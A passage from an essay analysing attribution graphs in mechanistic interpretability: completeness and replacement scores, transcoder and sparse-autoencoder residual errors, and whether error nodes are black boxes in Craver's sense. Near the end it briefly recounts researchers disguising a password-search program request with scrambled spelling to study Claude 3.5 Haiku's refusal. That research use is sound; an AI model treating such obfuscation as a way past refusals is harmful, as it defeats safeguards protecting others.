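| Total | 2.53 | | 2.034 |

The completeness score is $2.034 / 2.53$, or about 0.80. So the graph accounts for four fifths of the inputs to its important nodes, but traces only half of the influence on the output back to the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues say completeness gives more "partial credit" than replacement, which rewards complete explanations.

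The figure of 0.80 counts only nodes that have inputs, which fits Ameisen and colleagues' description of the score as measuring how much of the most important nodes' inputs a graph accounts for. A program could also include the token and error nodes in the average and give each a score of 1, since no error flows into them. The same graph would then score $3.034 / 3.53$, or about 0.86, and the error nodes would raise the completeness score. Comparing scores from different programs therefore depends on which nodes each program counts. It also depends on whether the graphs are complete or pruned, because nodes removed by pruning count as errors.

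### Why long paths lower the replacement score

Suppose every node on a chain gets 80% of its input from the node before it and 20% from an error node. Completeness is 0.8 however long the chain is. The replacement score is $0.8^n$ for a chain of $n$ steps, which is 0.64 for two steps, 0.41 for four and 0.21 for seven. Even quite good transcoders therefore get a low replacement score when the paths are long.

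This is probably the main reason cross-layer transcoders do better on this score. Ameisen and colleagues give example graphs for a prompt about interviews with patent examiners, which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". The graph from a cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while the graph from per-layer transcoders scored 0.78 and 0.37. The two graphs account for almost the same share of their nodes' inputs, but the cross-layer graph traces far more influence back to the prompt.

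Path length can explain a gap of this size. In the example graphs for the Copenhagen prompt, the average path from a token to the output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones. If each step keeps the share given by the completeness score, the replacement scores would be about $0.80^{2.3} = 0.60$ and $0.78^{3.7} = 0.40$, close to the actual 0.61 and 0.37. This is only a rough check because the path lengths and the scores come from different prompts.

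A higher replacement score is therefore ambiguous. The graph may have shorter paths because the transcoder has removed pointless repetition, or because it skips steps that the original model takes. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a cross-layer transcoder has a different causal structure from the original, which makes it more likely that the two use different mechanisms. Neither score can reveal such a difference, since both are calculated from the copy. Researchers need to intervene on the original model to detect it, as with the acronym prompt.

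### Reconstruction errors and match rates

Ameisen and colleagues also report how well the transcoders reconstruct the MLP outputs over many prompts. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with an average of 88 features active per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the error was 21.7%, with 235 active features. The Haiku error was larger even though its transcoder had three times as many features in total, presumably because a more capable model has more to reproduce.

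These percentages may make the errors look smaller than they are. The training objective uses squared errors, and if the reported percentages do too, the typical error vector is about 34% as long as the output it belongs to in the 18-layer model and 47% as long in Haiku (with both measured relative to the average output). The percentages are also averages over layers, which can hide large differences between layers. Mazur and colleagues found that some of the transcoders in their image model left 30% of the variance unexplained and others 0.1%.

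The 50% match rate for the copy of the 18-layer model comes from a test without error terms. Ameisen and colleagues drew the prompts at random from the Pile, a public collection of text, excluding its books. One prompt ends with "the optical fiber 104 is optically", and the next word is "coupled". They used only correct but unconfident predictions, to filter out what they call "boring" tokens.

This choice makes it hard to generalize from the 50% figure. A model predicts much of ordinary text with near certainty, and a copy would probably get most of those tokens right, so leaving them out probably lowered the figure. Leaving out the tokens that the original got wrong may have raised it, since the original may have been unsure about many of them and a small error could easily have changed its answer. The test is also demanding because errors accumulate and the transcoders were trained only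 on the original's undistorted activations. On balance, 50% is probably too low for ordinary text, though it is hard to say by how much.

### Figures from 2026

In 2025, few people outside Anthropic could have produced such figures for a cross-layer transcoder. Ready-made transcoders now exist for many open models. The *circuit-tracer* page on PyPI lists them for Google's Gemma-2 and Gemma-3, Llama-3.2, Qwen-3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, covering models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Most are per-layer, but a few are cross-layer.

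*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders. It reports that on GPT-2 and the one-billion-parameter version of Llama-3.2, the transcoders explain about 70–80% of the variance in the MLP outputs. The graphs score about 0.8 for replacement and 0.95 for completeness. An example graph for GPT-2, on the prompt 'The opposite of "large" is', scores 0.77 for replacement.

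These transcoders seem to reconstruct the MLP outputs less accurately than Ameisen and colleagues' best one, leaving 20–30% of the variance unexplained rather than 11.5%. Yet on average their graphs score much higher than Ameisen and colleagues' example (0.8 against 0.61 for replacement, 0.95 against 0.80 for completeness). Draye and colleagues do not name the prompts they averaged over, but if most were as simple as the one about opposites, that might explain the difference. Shorter paths or a more generous way of counting nodes could also have raised the scores.

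A smaller reconstruction error does not guarantee a better graph. Draye and colleagues describe the reconstruction error as a proxy for the replacement score, the real target. When they trained on the replacement score directly, the results were unstable and noisy.

In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report an even higher figure. They study systems that let an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks over many steps, keep notes between conversations. The agent picks out facts to store, decides what to do when a new fact conflicts with an old one, and later uses its notes to answer questions. They drew graphs for each of these operations in four Qwen-3 models, using per-layer transcoders. To check the transcoders, they compared each copy's most likely next token with the original model's on 50 prompts per operation. The two agreed on between 97.3%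 and 98.7% of the prompts, depending on the model.

The figures may be high partly because the prompts are easy. Each ends partway through structured text, so the model has few options for what to write next. When choosing what to do with a stored fact, for example, it has only four permitted answers: add, update, delete or none. The differences between the models are also small. With 150 prompts per model, 97.3% is 146 matches and 98.7% is 148.

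A more serious problem is that Mao and colleagues do not state whether the copies in this test included error terms. Error terms would have made the copies match the originals, apart from rounding, however poor the transcoders were. Two details make this hard to rule out. The average KL divergence between the copies' and the originals' next-token probabilities (zero for identical predictions) was below 0.003, which is very low for copies with 28 to 40 transcoders in a row. The smallest and largest models also used sparser transcoders than the other two. Sparser transcoders usually reconstruct less well, but the copies of these two models matched their originals slightly more often.

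Whether the copies ran with error terms matters for one of the study's main findings. In the smallest model, Mao and colleagues found features that affect decisions about stored facts, but none that clearly affect fact extraction or question answering. They cite the 98.7% match to rule out poor transcoders as the reason. The match is some evidence for this, but only if the copies ran without error terms. Otherwise, the missing features could be hidden in the errors.

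Agreement with the original model depends on which tokens are tested, so the difference between 50% and 98.7% doesn't show that transcoders became twice as good in a year. A copy that agrees with the original on 98% of easy tokens and 50% of hard ones would score about 93% on text in which nine tokens in ten are easy. The same copy would score 50% on a set like Ameisen and colleagues', which leaves out the easy tokens. Graph scores also depend on the choice of prompts, the length of the paths and the rules for counting nodes.

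Comparisons within a single study are much more reliable. Ameisen and colleagues calculated both graph scores on the same 260 prompts for transcoders of different types and sizes, all trained on the 18-layer model. The largest gain came from switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders. Adding features also helped a good deal, but each increase helped less than the one before.

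## What the residual contains

How much a residual matters depends on what is in it. Interpretability researchers call the unexplained part of a model "dark matter", but they use the phrase for several quantities. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) lists the share of variance in a model's activations that the features miss, the share of influence in an attribution graph that passes through error nodes, and the prompts that researchers failed to explain to their own satisfaction. Nobody has a way to convert one of these figures into another.

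Most experiments on dark matter use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), whose error is $e = x - \hat{x}$, the activation minus its reconstruction. SAEs reconstruct activations rather than a layer's computation, so these findings only partly apply to the error nodes of attribution graphs.

### Four possible contents

In *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Evan Anders and Joseph Bloom considered several reasons why SAEs fall short. Researchers might be bad at training them, or might allow too few active features per token. Part of the signal might be too dense for an SAE to learn, or the basic assumptions behind SAEs might be wrong. Later studies have mostly refined these suggestions, leaving four candidates for what an error contains.

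The residual could be noise. A language model computes the same activations whenever it receives the same prompt, so noise here means variation that the model doesn't use. The residual could also consist of features that the SAE has not learned, perhaps because they are rare. Or the model could store information in a form that sparse features represent poorly. A dense component, for example, is active on nearly every input, so representing it with features would incur the sparsity penalty almost all the time.

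Finally, the SAE itself could introduce the error. If it activates a feature by mistake and adds a vector $f$ to the reconstruction, the error contains $-f$, which cancels the mistake. Removing the error leaves $f$ in place and may well harm the model's output, even though the error held no information the model needed about the prompt.

The candidates lead to different predictions:

| Content of the error | As the number of features grows | Linear prediction from the activation | Effect of removing it |
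|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Hardly shrinks | Usually poor | Little or none |
| Missing features | Keeps shrinking | Good | Harm where those features matter |
| Dense structure | Levels off | Good | Harm on most text |
| Mistakes by the SAE | Levels off | Poor | Harm, because the mistakes remain |

### Larger dictionaries

Leo Gao and colleagues found that an SAE's error falls as its dictionary (its set of features) grows, following a power law plus a constant. The constant is the error that would remain however many features they added. As a control, they trained SAEs on random Gaussian data with the same number of dimensions as the activations. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, the exponent was about −0.26 for the activations of GPT-2 small and −0.04 for the random data. Leaving the constant aside, doubling the dictionary reduces the error by about 16% on real activations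 and 3% on random data. Because the error on random data falls so slowly, a dense, unstructured component in the activations could look like a constant. Gao and colleagues suggested this explanation but did not establish it.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted the same kind of curve to SAEs for layer 20 of Google's Gemma 2 9B. With $d$ features, the share of variance unexplained was about

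$$0.186 + 2.708\, d^{-0.317}.$$

This gives an error of 31% for 16,384 features and 22% for about a million, so multiplying the number of features by 64 removes less than a third of the error. The curve levels off at 18.6%, but that figure is an extrapolation for one way of training SAEs at one layer, and a different method might get below it.

The shrinking part of the curve suggests missing features, but a larger dictionary can also reduce the error by splitting an existing feature into several narrower ones. Patrick Leask and colleagues tested for this by moving features from a larger SAE into a smaller one trained on the same activations. The survey reports that features unlike any in the smaller SAE improved its reconstructions, and that adding all of them reduced its squared error by about 10%. So the smaller SAE had missed something, though the test depends on how one distinguishes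 a new feature from a variant of an old one.

Some structure in the residual falls between a missing feature and something an SAE cannot capture. The survey describes models that represent quantities, such as years or the number of characters in a line, along curves. An SAE covers a curve with many features, each active on a short stretch of it. In experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, the reconstruction of such curves kept improving long after the number of SAE features reached the number of dimensions in the curve's space. So the error from a curve may shrink very slowly, with no fixed lower limit.

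### Predicting the error

Missing features should be easy to detect with linear regression. Suppose an activation is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength, and an SAE lacks one feature whose direction $v$ has length 1 and is nearly perpendicular to the rest. The feature's strength is then about $v^{\top}x$, and the error is

$$e \approx v\,(v^{\top}x),$$

which is a linear function of $x$. The same holds if the SAE misses a dense component confined to certain directions. But an SAE's own mistakes, which come from features switching on and off at their thresholds, should be harder to predict this way.

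Engels and colleagues ran this test on SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They collected about 247,000 activations from the Pile, fitted a linear prediction of the error on 150,000 of them and tested it on the rest. The prediction explained 15–72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE, and less when the SAE had more features or allowed more of them to be active. This is what one would expect if larger SAEs learn the predictable part first. The squared length of the error was easier to predict, with 70–95% of its variance explained.

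The SAE reconstructions were about 10% too short, but this shrinkage alone does not explain the error. If it did, the error would be a scaled-down copy of the activation, and the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity close to 1. The actual similarity was about 0.5.

Engels and colleagues call what the linear prediction misses "nonlinear error". With the number of active features per token held fixed, its size hardly changed as the dictionary grew at the middle layers they studied most closely, but it fell somewhat at other layers. To see whether it differed in kind from linear error, they took an SAE with 16,000 features whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equally large, and trained a new SAE on each. The SAE trained on linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained, and the one trained on nonlinear error left 59%. Features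 from the linear error also scored about five percentage points higher on an automated test of interpretability.

These gaps are small. If the linear error were a collection of missing features and the nonlinear error contained none, the second SAE should have done much worse. Another of their tests gives somewhat stronger support. The squared length of a sum of nearly perpendicular features should be linearly predictable from the activation, and this was notably more true of the linear error. Still, the names can suggest too much. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that a good linear prediction does not identify any interpretable features, and that the remainder may contain things other than nonlinear structure. The survey also notes that the scores weight each dimension of the error equally, however much it varies, so a score of 50% does not mean that half of the total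 error is predictable.

In its published abstract, *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* proposes a new category, "introduced error", for error that the SAE itself adds. One possible source is the encoder, the half of the SAE that determines which features are active and how strongly. Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best combination of the same features. This reduced the unexplained variance by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged, so the encoder's imperfections account for little of the nonlinear error. If the SAE introduces that error, the cause must lie mainly in the features or in the limit on how many can be active at once.

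Evidence for missing features also comes from training SAEs on narrower text. In *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), researchers trained SAEs for Gemma 2 9B on clinical text and compared them with general-purpose ones. The clinical SAEs left smaller errors, and a larger share of what they left was nonlinear. A general-purpose SAE has to divide its features among all subjects, so it probably lacks many clinical ones, and these end up in its error. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) builds on the same idea. Its method keeps the old SAE and trains a second one on the old one's errors in a particular field, so that

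$$x = \hat{x} + \hat{e} + e_2,$$

where $\hat{e}$ is the second SAE's reconstruction of the error and $e_2$ is the new, smaller error. Researchers can repeat this for other fields without changing the original features.

The error may contain only some of the features that an SAE lacks, because features already in the dictionary can absorb the others. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives a condition for when a missing feature can stay in the error. Roughly, the missing feature has to vary enough while the features already in the dictionary are inactive. A "labrador" feature fails this test if the dictionary contains "dog", because labradors never appear without dogs. In the best dictionary, the "dog" feature then absorbs the labrador direction, however different the two directions are.

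### Removing the error

In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues were among the first to include SAE errors in a circuit as separate nodes. They trained SAEs for Pythia-70M, a small open model, on the outputs of its attention and MLP components and on the residual stream. The errors accounted for 1–15% of the variance. The task was to choose the right form of a verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like", which should continue with "does" rather than "do".

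They measured how much of this ability a circuit $C$ preserves by setting every node outside it to its average value and calculating

$$F = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m$ is the model's preference for one verb form over the other, $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is a circuit with no nodes. Circuits of fewer than 100 nodes preserved most of the ability, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to preserve half. But performance collapsed when Marks and colleagues removed the error nodes for the residual stream. Removing the error nodes for attention and the MLPs did less damage. *RelP* (2025) reports the same pattern for circuits found with another method of estimating each node's effect.

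The contrast is not very surprising, because an SAE on the residual stream has to reconstruct everything the model has computed so far at that position, so removing its error disturbs all of it. The error at an MLP affects only what that MLP adds. The error nodes in Ameisen and colleagues' attribution graphs belong to MLPs, so the milder result is more relevant.

The errors also don't form a second circuit that could do the task alone. When Marks and colleagues disabled just a few features in their circuit, the model could no longer do the task, even with all the errors left in place. In this case, the model needed both the features and the errors. They also found that error nodes accounted for less of the total effect in circuits built with better SAEs, which suggests that some of the missing contribution had moved into features.

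Whether errors do more damage than their size would suggest depends on what they are compared with. In 2024 Wes Gurnee called SAE errors "pathological", because putting an SAE's reconstruction into the model worsened its predictions more than a random change of the same size did. Engels and colleagues report that this gap disappeared in two follow-up studies, which made the random change along the difference between two randomly chosen activations. Real activations differ only in certain ways, and a model is probably more sensitive to those differences than to a change in an arbitrary direction. SAE errors therefore look no worse than ordinary variation of the same size, but they do look worse than random noise, which counts against the view that they have no effect on the model's output.

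Engels and colleagues also replaced layer 20's activations in Gemma 2 9B with the SAE's reconstruction, added back either the linear or the nonlinear error, and measured how much the model's predictions recovered. Each part helped roughly in proportion to its size, the linear part perhaps slightly more. Omitting the nonlinear error therefore makes the predictions worse, but this experiment cannot show whether adding it back helps because it contains information or because it cancels the SAE's mistakes.

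An average over much text can also hide large differences between behaviours. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an experiment in which researchers split a model's representation of a concept into a small part, aligned with directions that strongly affect the model's output, and a remainder. The small part made up 6–7% of the variance. Swapping it for the corresponding part of another concept put that concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5%. These parts were not SAE errors, but the result shows that an error of a few percent could contain anywhere from almost none to nearly all of what matters for a particular output.

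### Errors that change with the features

Researchers who use an attribution graph to predict the effect of an intervention assume that the errors will stay as they were. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) directly tests this assumption for SAEs by intervening on features and recording the exact activity of the features downstream. Combining this activity with the error from after the intervention reproduced the effect almost perfectly, as it must. When the error from before the intervention was used instead, the prediction was off by an average of 0.269 logits. Predicting no change was off by an average of 0.237 logits in the same study, though possibly on a different set of interventions.

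Thresholds can explain why exact knowledge of every feature could give a worse prediction than assuming no change. Suppose an SAE feature becomes active only when its input exceeds 1, and an intervention raises the input from 0.9 to 1.1. Before the intervention, the feature is inactive and the whole 0.9 is in the error. Afterwards, the feature is active at 1.1 and the error is zero. Someone who adds the old error to the new feature value gets 2.0 instead of 1.1, and so predicts a change of 1.1 when the true change is 0.2.

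In line with this, the study found that adding newly active features to a prediction while keeping the old error made the prediction worse. If thresholds are the reason, part of the error consists of features the SAE already has, at strengths too low for it to register, rather than noise or undiscovered concepts.

### From autoencoders to transcoders

Transcoders are trained with the same kind of sparsity penalty as SAEs, so they should also miss rare features and dense components. Many also use thresholds, so features whose activations fall just below the threshold will end up in the residual. These general findings probably carry over to transcoders, but the percentages do not, because they depend on the model, the layer and the training.

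The linear prediction test needs a change to make sense for transcoders. A missing SAE feature is a linear function of the SAE's input activation. With a transcoder, the MLP's nonlinear function lies between the input $x$ and the output $y$, so a feature missing from the reconstruction could be a nonlinear function of $x$, which a linear prediction from $x$ would miss. Predicting the residual from $y$ would be closer to what Engels and colleagues did. Without some such change, researchers could easily mistake missing features for computation that no feature can express.

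Transcoders also have a source of error that SAEs lack. A transcoder may have the right features for an MLP's output but be unable to compute from the input how strong each should be. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, argue that this happens because a transcoder approximates a layer with simpler functions of a different kind. For example, Jack Lindsey and colleagues, as summarized in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describe transcoder features that act as a lookup table for addition, with a separate feature for each sum. If the original MLP uses a more general method, any sums missing from the table will end up in the residual, and more features will fill in the table without revealing the method.

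There is much less direct evidence about what transcoder residuals contain. In Ameisen and colleagues' comparison, larger transcoders gave better graphs, with diminishing gains. This is consistent with larger transcoders capturing features that smaller ones missed, but also with their acting as finer lookup tables. Bushnaq and colleagues give a reason to take the second possibility seriously. They decomposed the weights of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into small parts. According to the survey, between 6,500 and 7,000 parts were in use whether they allowed half or four times as many parts as in their main run. But in transcoders for the same model, the number of features in use grew with the size of the dictionary, which Bushnaq and colleagues interpret as features splitting.

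Their own method has a remainder too, because the parts they find need not add up exactly to the original weights. They include an extra component for the difference. The decomposition also fails under some tests. According to the survey, the researchers could still change the model's output drastically by searching for the worst combination of supposedly unimportant parts to remove. So the steady count of parts suggests but does not establish how many the model really has.

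Removing all the residuals clearly changes what a model does, as the tests of copies without error terms showed. The image model's pictures changed mainly in their textures and small objects. The residuals may have held this fine detail, but Mazur and colleagues caution that small errors can compound over the model's 16 layers and four steps. The changes might therefore come from accumulated error, with no single residual containing a texture or an object. Restoring the residual at one layer at a time would help to distinguish these explanations, as would splitting it into linear and nonlinear parts first.

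### One residual or several

At least for SAEs, no single candidate fits the results. Noise would not affect the output as much as the errors do. If the error consisted only of missing features, its nonlinear part should shrink as the dictionary grows, but at the best-studied layers it hardly does. Mistakes by the SAE cannot easily explain why so much of the error is linearly predictable, or why SAEs trained on clinical text leave less linearly predictable error.

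In layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, an SAE with 16,000 features leaves about 31% of the variance unexplained, split about equally between linear and nonlinear error, or roughly 15.5% each. As the SAE grows, the unexplained variance levels off at 18.6%. If the nonlinear error stays constant, as Engels and colleagues assume, about 3 of those 18.6 points must be linear error that no number of features removes. A dense component would show up in this part. The rest of the linear error shrinks as the SAE grows and is the best candidate for missing features.

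| Part of the variance | 16,000 features | One million features |
|---|---|---|
| Missing features | 12.5% | 3.3% |
| Persistent linear error | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Nonlinear error | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Total unexplained | 31.1% | 21.9% |

On these numbers, missing features make up about 40% of the smaller SAE's error and 15% of the larger one's, while the nonlinear share rises from half to about 70%. The exact figures are unreliable because they depend on the extrapolated curve and on treating the linear prediction scores as shares of the total. The shift toward nonlinear error is more credible, since it requires only that one part of the error shrinks as the SAE grows and another part doesn't. Researchers therefore cannot assume that a large SAE's error resembles a small one's.

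The mixture should also vary with the prompt. Engels and colleagues found that large SAEs mostly reconstruct poorly the same passages that small ones do, so the errors are concentrated in certain contexts. The error on a prompt about an unusual subject may contain many features that a specialized dictionary would capture, while the error on an ordinary sentence may be mostly nonlinear. Some of the error may also be traceable to earlier components. Engels and colleagues could predict 6–10% of the error at layer 20 from those components' SAE outputs, a connection that attribution graphs leave out.

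## Is an error node a filler term?

An error node marks a place in an attribution graph where something contributes to the output and nobody knows what it is. Craver's black boxes and filler terms play a similar part in descriptions of biological mechanisms, which suggests the following argument:

1. A black box or filler term holds a place in a description of a mechanism and leaves open what fills it.
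2. An error node holds a place in an attribution graph, and nobody can tell what it does.
3. An error node is therefore a black box or a filler term.
4. A description of a mechanism with such gaps is a mechanism sketch.
5. An attribution graph with error nodes is therefore a mechanism sketch.

The first premise only restates Craver. The fourth premise needs a qualification, because a description whose gaps researchers can readily fill is a schema rather than a sketch. Nobody can fill in an error node from the features already in the graph, so the qualification does not affect the argument about error nodes.

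The step to the third line is harder to justify. The first premise is about descriptions of a mechanism, and the second is about a graph of the local replacement model. Nothing is missing from that model at an error node, because the model adds a fixed vector at that layer and position, and researchers know every number in it.

The gap appears only when someone uses the graph to describe the original model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that a graph explains the replacement model first, and the original only if the replacement is faithful to it. The paper compares replacement models to model organisms, the species biologists study as manageable substitutes for others.

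In one example, researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph includes a feature for Texas. When the researchers replaced it with one for California, Haiku itself answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". This change in the original model's answer gives some reason to read the graph as a description of that model, although both features belong to the transcoder.

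The argument requires this reading as an extra premise. Ameisen and colleagues would presumably accept it, since they study the copy to understand the original. On this reading, an error node marks a place in the original where an MLP adds something to the residual stream that the features do not account for.

### Earlier uses of the vocabulary

Nobody seems to have published this argument, but several authors have applied parts of Craver's vocabulary to neural networks. The closest work is *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024), which criticises many interpretability studies for treating the discovery of a component with a causal effect as an explanation of the behaviour. Such a study may locate a neuron without specifying its operation, or map a circuit without dividing it into a sequence of activities.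 Citing Craver, the paper warns that presenting incomplete mechanisms as explanations can lead to a false sense of understanding.

Vilas and colleagues give factual recall as one example. Researchers had found that middle MLP layers in a GPT model carry factual information, but a later study showed that intervening there is not necessarily an effective way to edit the facts. Vilas and colleagues suggest that the original researchers may have misdescribed what those layers do because they had never worked out the process step by step. A phrase such as "this layer stores the fact" would be a harmful filler term because it sounds like a description of an activity and hides the missing steps, whereas an error node at least makes it obvious that something is missing.

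Rabiza also uses the term "mechanism sketch", but for a different gap. Rabiza calls functional analyses of deep networks sketches because they intentionally omit details of the physical system that runs the network. An attribution graph would be a sketch by that standard even if its transcoders were perfect. But interpretability researchers seldom want to know about the hardware, and Machamer, Darden and Craver let each field choose the level at which its explanations stop. An error node is a gap at the level interpretability researchers have chosen to explain.

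Williams and colleagues use the word for an earlier stage of research. They argue that behavioural data can suggest sketches of a mechanism, which researchers then test against the model's internals. None of these uses settles what to call a gap that remains after researchers have looked inside the model and measured what they could not interpret.

### Black box or filler term?

A filler term hides a gap in an explanation by naming a role. For example, saying that a brain region "encodes" information sounds like an account of what the region does. The label "error" gives the node no role in producing the output and means only that the transcoder's reconstruction was off. This makes the node more like an empty box or a question mark in a diagram, so "black box" describes it better than "filler term".

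The error node also passes Craver's test for a harmless gap. He counts a gap as harmless if everyone acknowledges the place-holder or if scientists can replace it with something familiar. Error nodes meet the first condition, since Ameisen and colleagues list them among the method's main limitations and discuss how future work might reduce them. They attribute the errors partly to transcoders having too few features, and the reconstruction error fell as they added more of them.

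Better training may help too. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, retrained a sparse autoencoder for one layer of GPT-2 to limit its largest errors on reworded sentences. The provable limit on those errors fell by about 90%, and the retrained autoencoder used 81% fewer active features. This is encouraging, but the study covered only one autoencoder and no attribution graphs. Other autoencoder studies found errors that level off as the number of features grows, so researchers may be unable to eliminate error nodes even if they intend them to be provisional. Craver's test for harmlessness requires only that people remember the gap is there.

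People could still forget the gap that an error node marks. Researchers can hide it by redrawing the graph for a wider audience. For example, Ameisen and colleagues' simplified diagram of the acronym graph shows only the prompt, the output and boxes for groups of features. Someone who sees only this diagram finds three unbroken paths from the prompt to "DAG" and no sign of the error nodes in the full graph. The word "error" may also mislead people, because it suggests noise or measurement mistakes, whereas the node can contain computation that the original model relies on.

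### A gap defined by subtraction

"Channel" was a placeholder for a kind of thing that might or might not have existed in the membrane. An error node is the difference between the MLP's output and the transcoder's, so it may not correspond to any one part of the model.

Two transcoders that imitate the same MLP can leave very different errors, which is a problem for treating an error node as a filler term. Suppose the MLP outputs $(3, -1)$. One transcoder produces $(2.6, -0.4)$, leaving an error of $(0.4, -0.6)$. Another produces $(3.1, -1.2)$, leaving an error of $(-0.1, 0.2)$. The errors point in almost opposite directions, although the model and the prompt are the same. If both errors stood for a missing part, changing the transcoder would have changed that part.

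Whether a graph needs error nodes can depend on which model produced the text. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) describes a way to trace how a reasoning model's computation differs from a base model's. The researchers add transcoder features to the base model so that it imitates the reasoning model, then explain a response that this imitation produced. Their graphs have no error nodes, though the researchers note that explaining a response from the reasoning model itself would require some. The imitation is equally imperfect in both cases, but its errors matter only when the graph is meant to explain the reasoning model.

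One reply is that features also depend on the method. Researchers get different features from dictionaries of different sizes, and Williams and colleagues see no reason to expect a single correct set. If a feature can count as a part even though it depends on the method, an error node's dependence on the transcoder cannot by itself disqualify it. A black box can also cover several parts at once, since Craver's definition requires only a gap in the description.

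This reply works for missing features and dense structure, which belong to the original model. It fails for any part of the error that only cancels the transcoder's own mistakes, because that part reflects a fault in the copy rather than something in the original model that the copy leaves out.

Researchers could try to separate the two by training several transcoders independently and looking for what their errors have in common. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite a similar comparison of sparse autoencoders, in which individual features varied between training runs while the subspaces they occupied were reproducible. A shared component of the errors could plausibly be something real that the method misses, but the evidence would not be conclusive, because transcoders trained the same way may make the same mistakes.

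### Arrows out but none in

Piccinini and Craver, in a passage that Rabiza quotes, define what a black box does by its inputs and outputs. The physiologists of the 1950s had such a box. They knew that the input was a change in voltage and the output was a change in permeability, and they lacked only the process in between. An error node has outputs but no inputs, so it breaks the causal chain that an ordinary black box would keep intact.

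Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which this ruins the explanation. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write a program that searches for passwords, disguising the request with scrambled spelling and capitals. Haiku refused. In the graph, refusal-related features are active where the answer begins, but almost all the nodes on the disguised words are error nodes, so the researchers can't trace what in the request set off the refusal. This doesn't surprise them, because a transcoder is likely to do badly on a prompt so unlike ordinary text.

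Such a graph would not be a finished interpretation under some definitions of the field. *Mechanistic?* (2024), a paper on the meaning of the word, reports that some researchers reserve "mechanistic interpretability" for explanations with a complete causal pathway from a model's inputs to its outputs. When influence begins at an error node, the pathway does not reach back to the prompt.

The original model does supply the missing inputs, however, since the residual $e(x) = \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)$ depends on the MLP's input $x$. This function is a proper black box, with both an input and an output. The chain breaks because of how Ameisen and colleagues draw the graph, and a different method could repair it, at least approximately.

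Until someone does, the graph can mislead. Suppose a word in the prompt affects the output only through residuals. The graph then contains no path from that word to the output, so a reader could easily conclude that the word made no difference. If the researchers had drawn an ordinary black box between the two, the graph would show the connection even though nobody could explain it. An error node shows that something unexplained arrives, but not which earlier steps it came from.

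### A constant in place of a part

Unlike a sodium channel, which responds when the voltage changes, an error node keeps the value it had on the original prompt, whatever researchers do to the rest of the graph. Ladner and Althoff argue that patching a replacement network for individual inputs, as error nodes do, partly defeats the purpose of mechanistic interpretability, which is to replicate the model's true mechanism.

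A short calculation shows how much the constant leaves out. Suppose an intervention changes an MLP's input from $x_0$ to $x_1$. The original MLP's output changes by $\text{MLP}(x_1) - \text{MLP}(x_0)$. In the copy, the stored error stays the same, so the output changes by only $\text{TC}(x_1) - \text{TC}(x_0)$. The difference between these responses is

$$[\text{MLP}(x_1) - \text{MLP}(x_0)] - [\text{TC}(x_1) - \text{TC}(x_0)] = e(x_1) - e(x_0).$$

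The copy therefore misses exactly the change the residual would have undergone. The harm to predictions about interventions depends on how much the residual varies rather than on its size, so even a small residual could spoil them if it varied a lot.

Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes inside the 18-layer model and its local replacement model, with attention fixed in both, and measured the effects at later layers. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The mismatch grew considerably from layer to layer. Frozen errors are only part of the cause, because the replacement model also keeps its normalization factors fixed, which the researchers suspect explains much of the mismatch in the size of the effects.

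Larger transcoders did not improve the copy's response to interventions. The directions of the effects matched about equally well at every size, with signs of a slight decline for the largest. But larger transcoders do reconstruct the MLP outputs more accurately, so the gap at each error node shrinks on the original prompt. If researchers were gradually filling in a missing part, both the reconstruction and the response to interventions should improve.

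Mechanists allow a mechanism that works only once, and an explanation of one output on one prompt may need only the value the residual had then. But Craver also values explanations because people can use them to work out what would happen if things were different, and the error node's constant value gives the wrong answer to that question. An ordinary black box leaves open how the missing part would respond, whereas a reader who takes the error node literally will wrongly believe that the missing part does not respond at all.

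The constancy may still be a convenient fiction, like the "fast enabling links" that Povich accepts as a black box in JIM, a model of object recognition. The fiction is harmless as long as nobody draws conclusions from it.

Researchers can also bound the residual over a range of inputs. Ladner and Althoff take a region around the vectors that different wordings of a sentence produce, and look for a number $\delta$ such that no entry of $\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)$ exceeds $\delta$ in absolute value anywhere in the region. For GPT-2, they found that this worst-case error tends to be larger in later layers. Both the bound they could prove and the largest errors they could find increased, so the trend is not just a result of a weak proof method. Such a bound limits how large the residual can be on similar sentences, but it does not show what the residual does.

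### A known value and an unknown role

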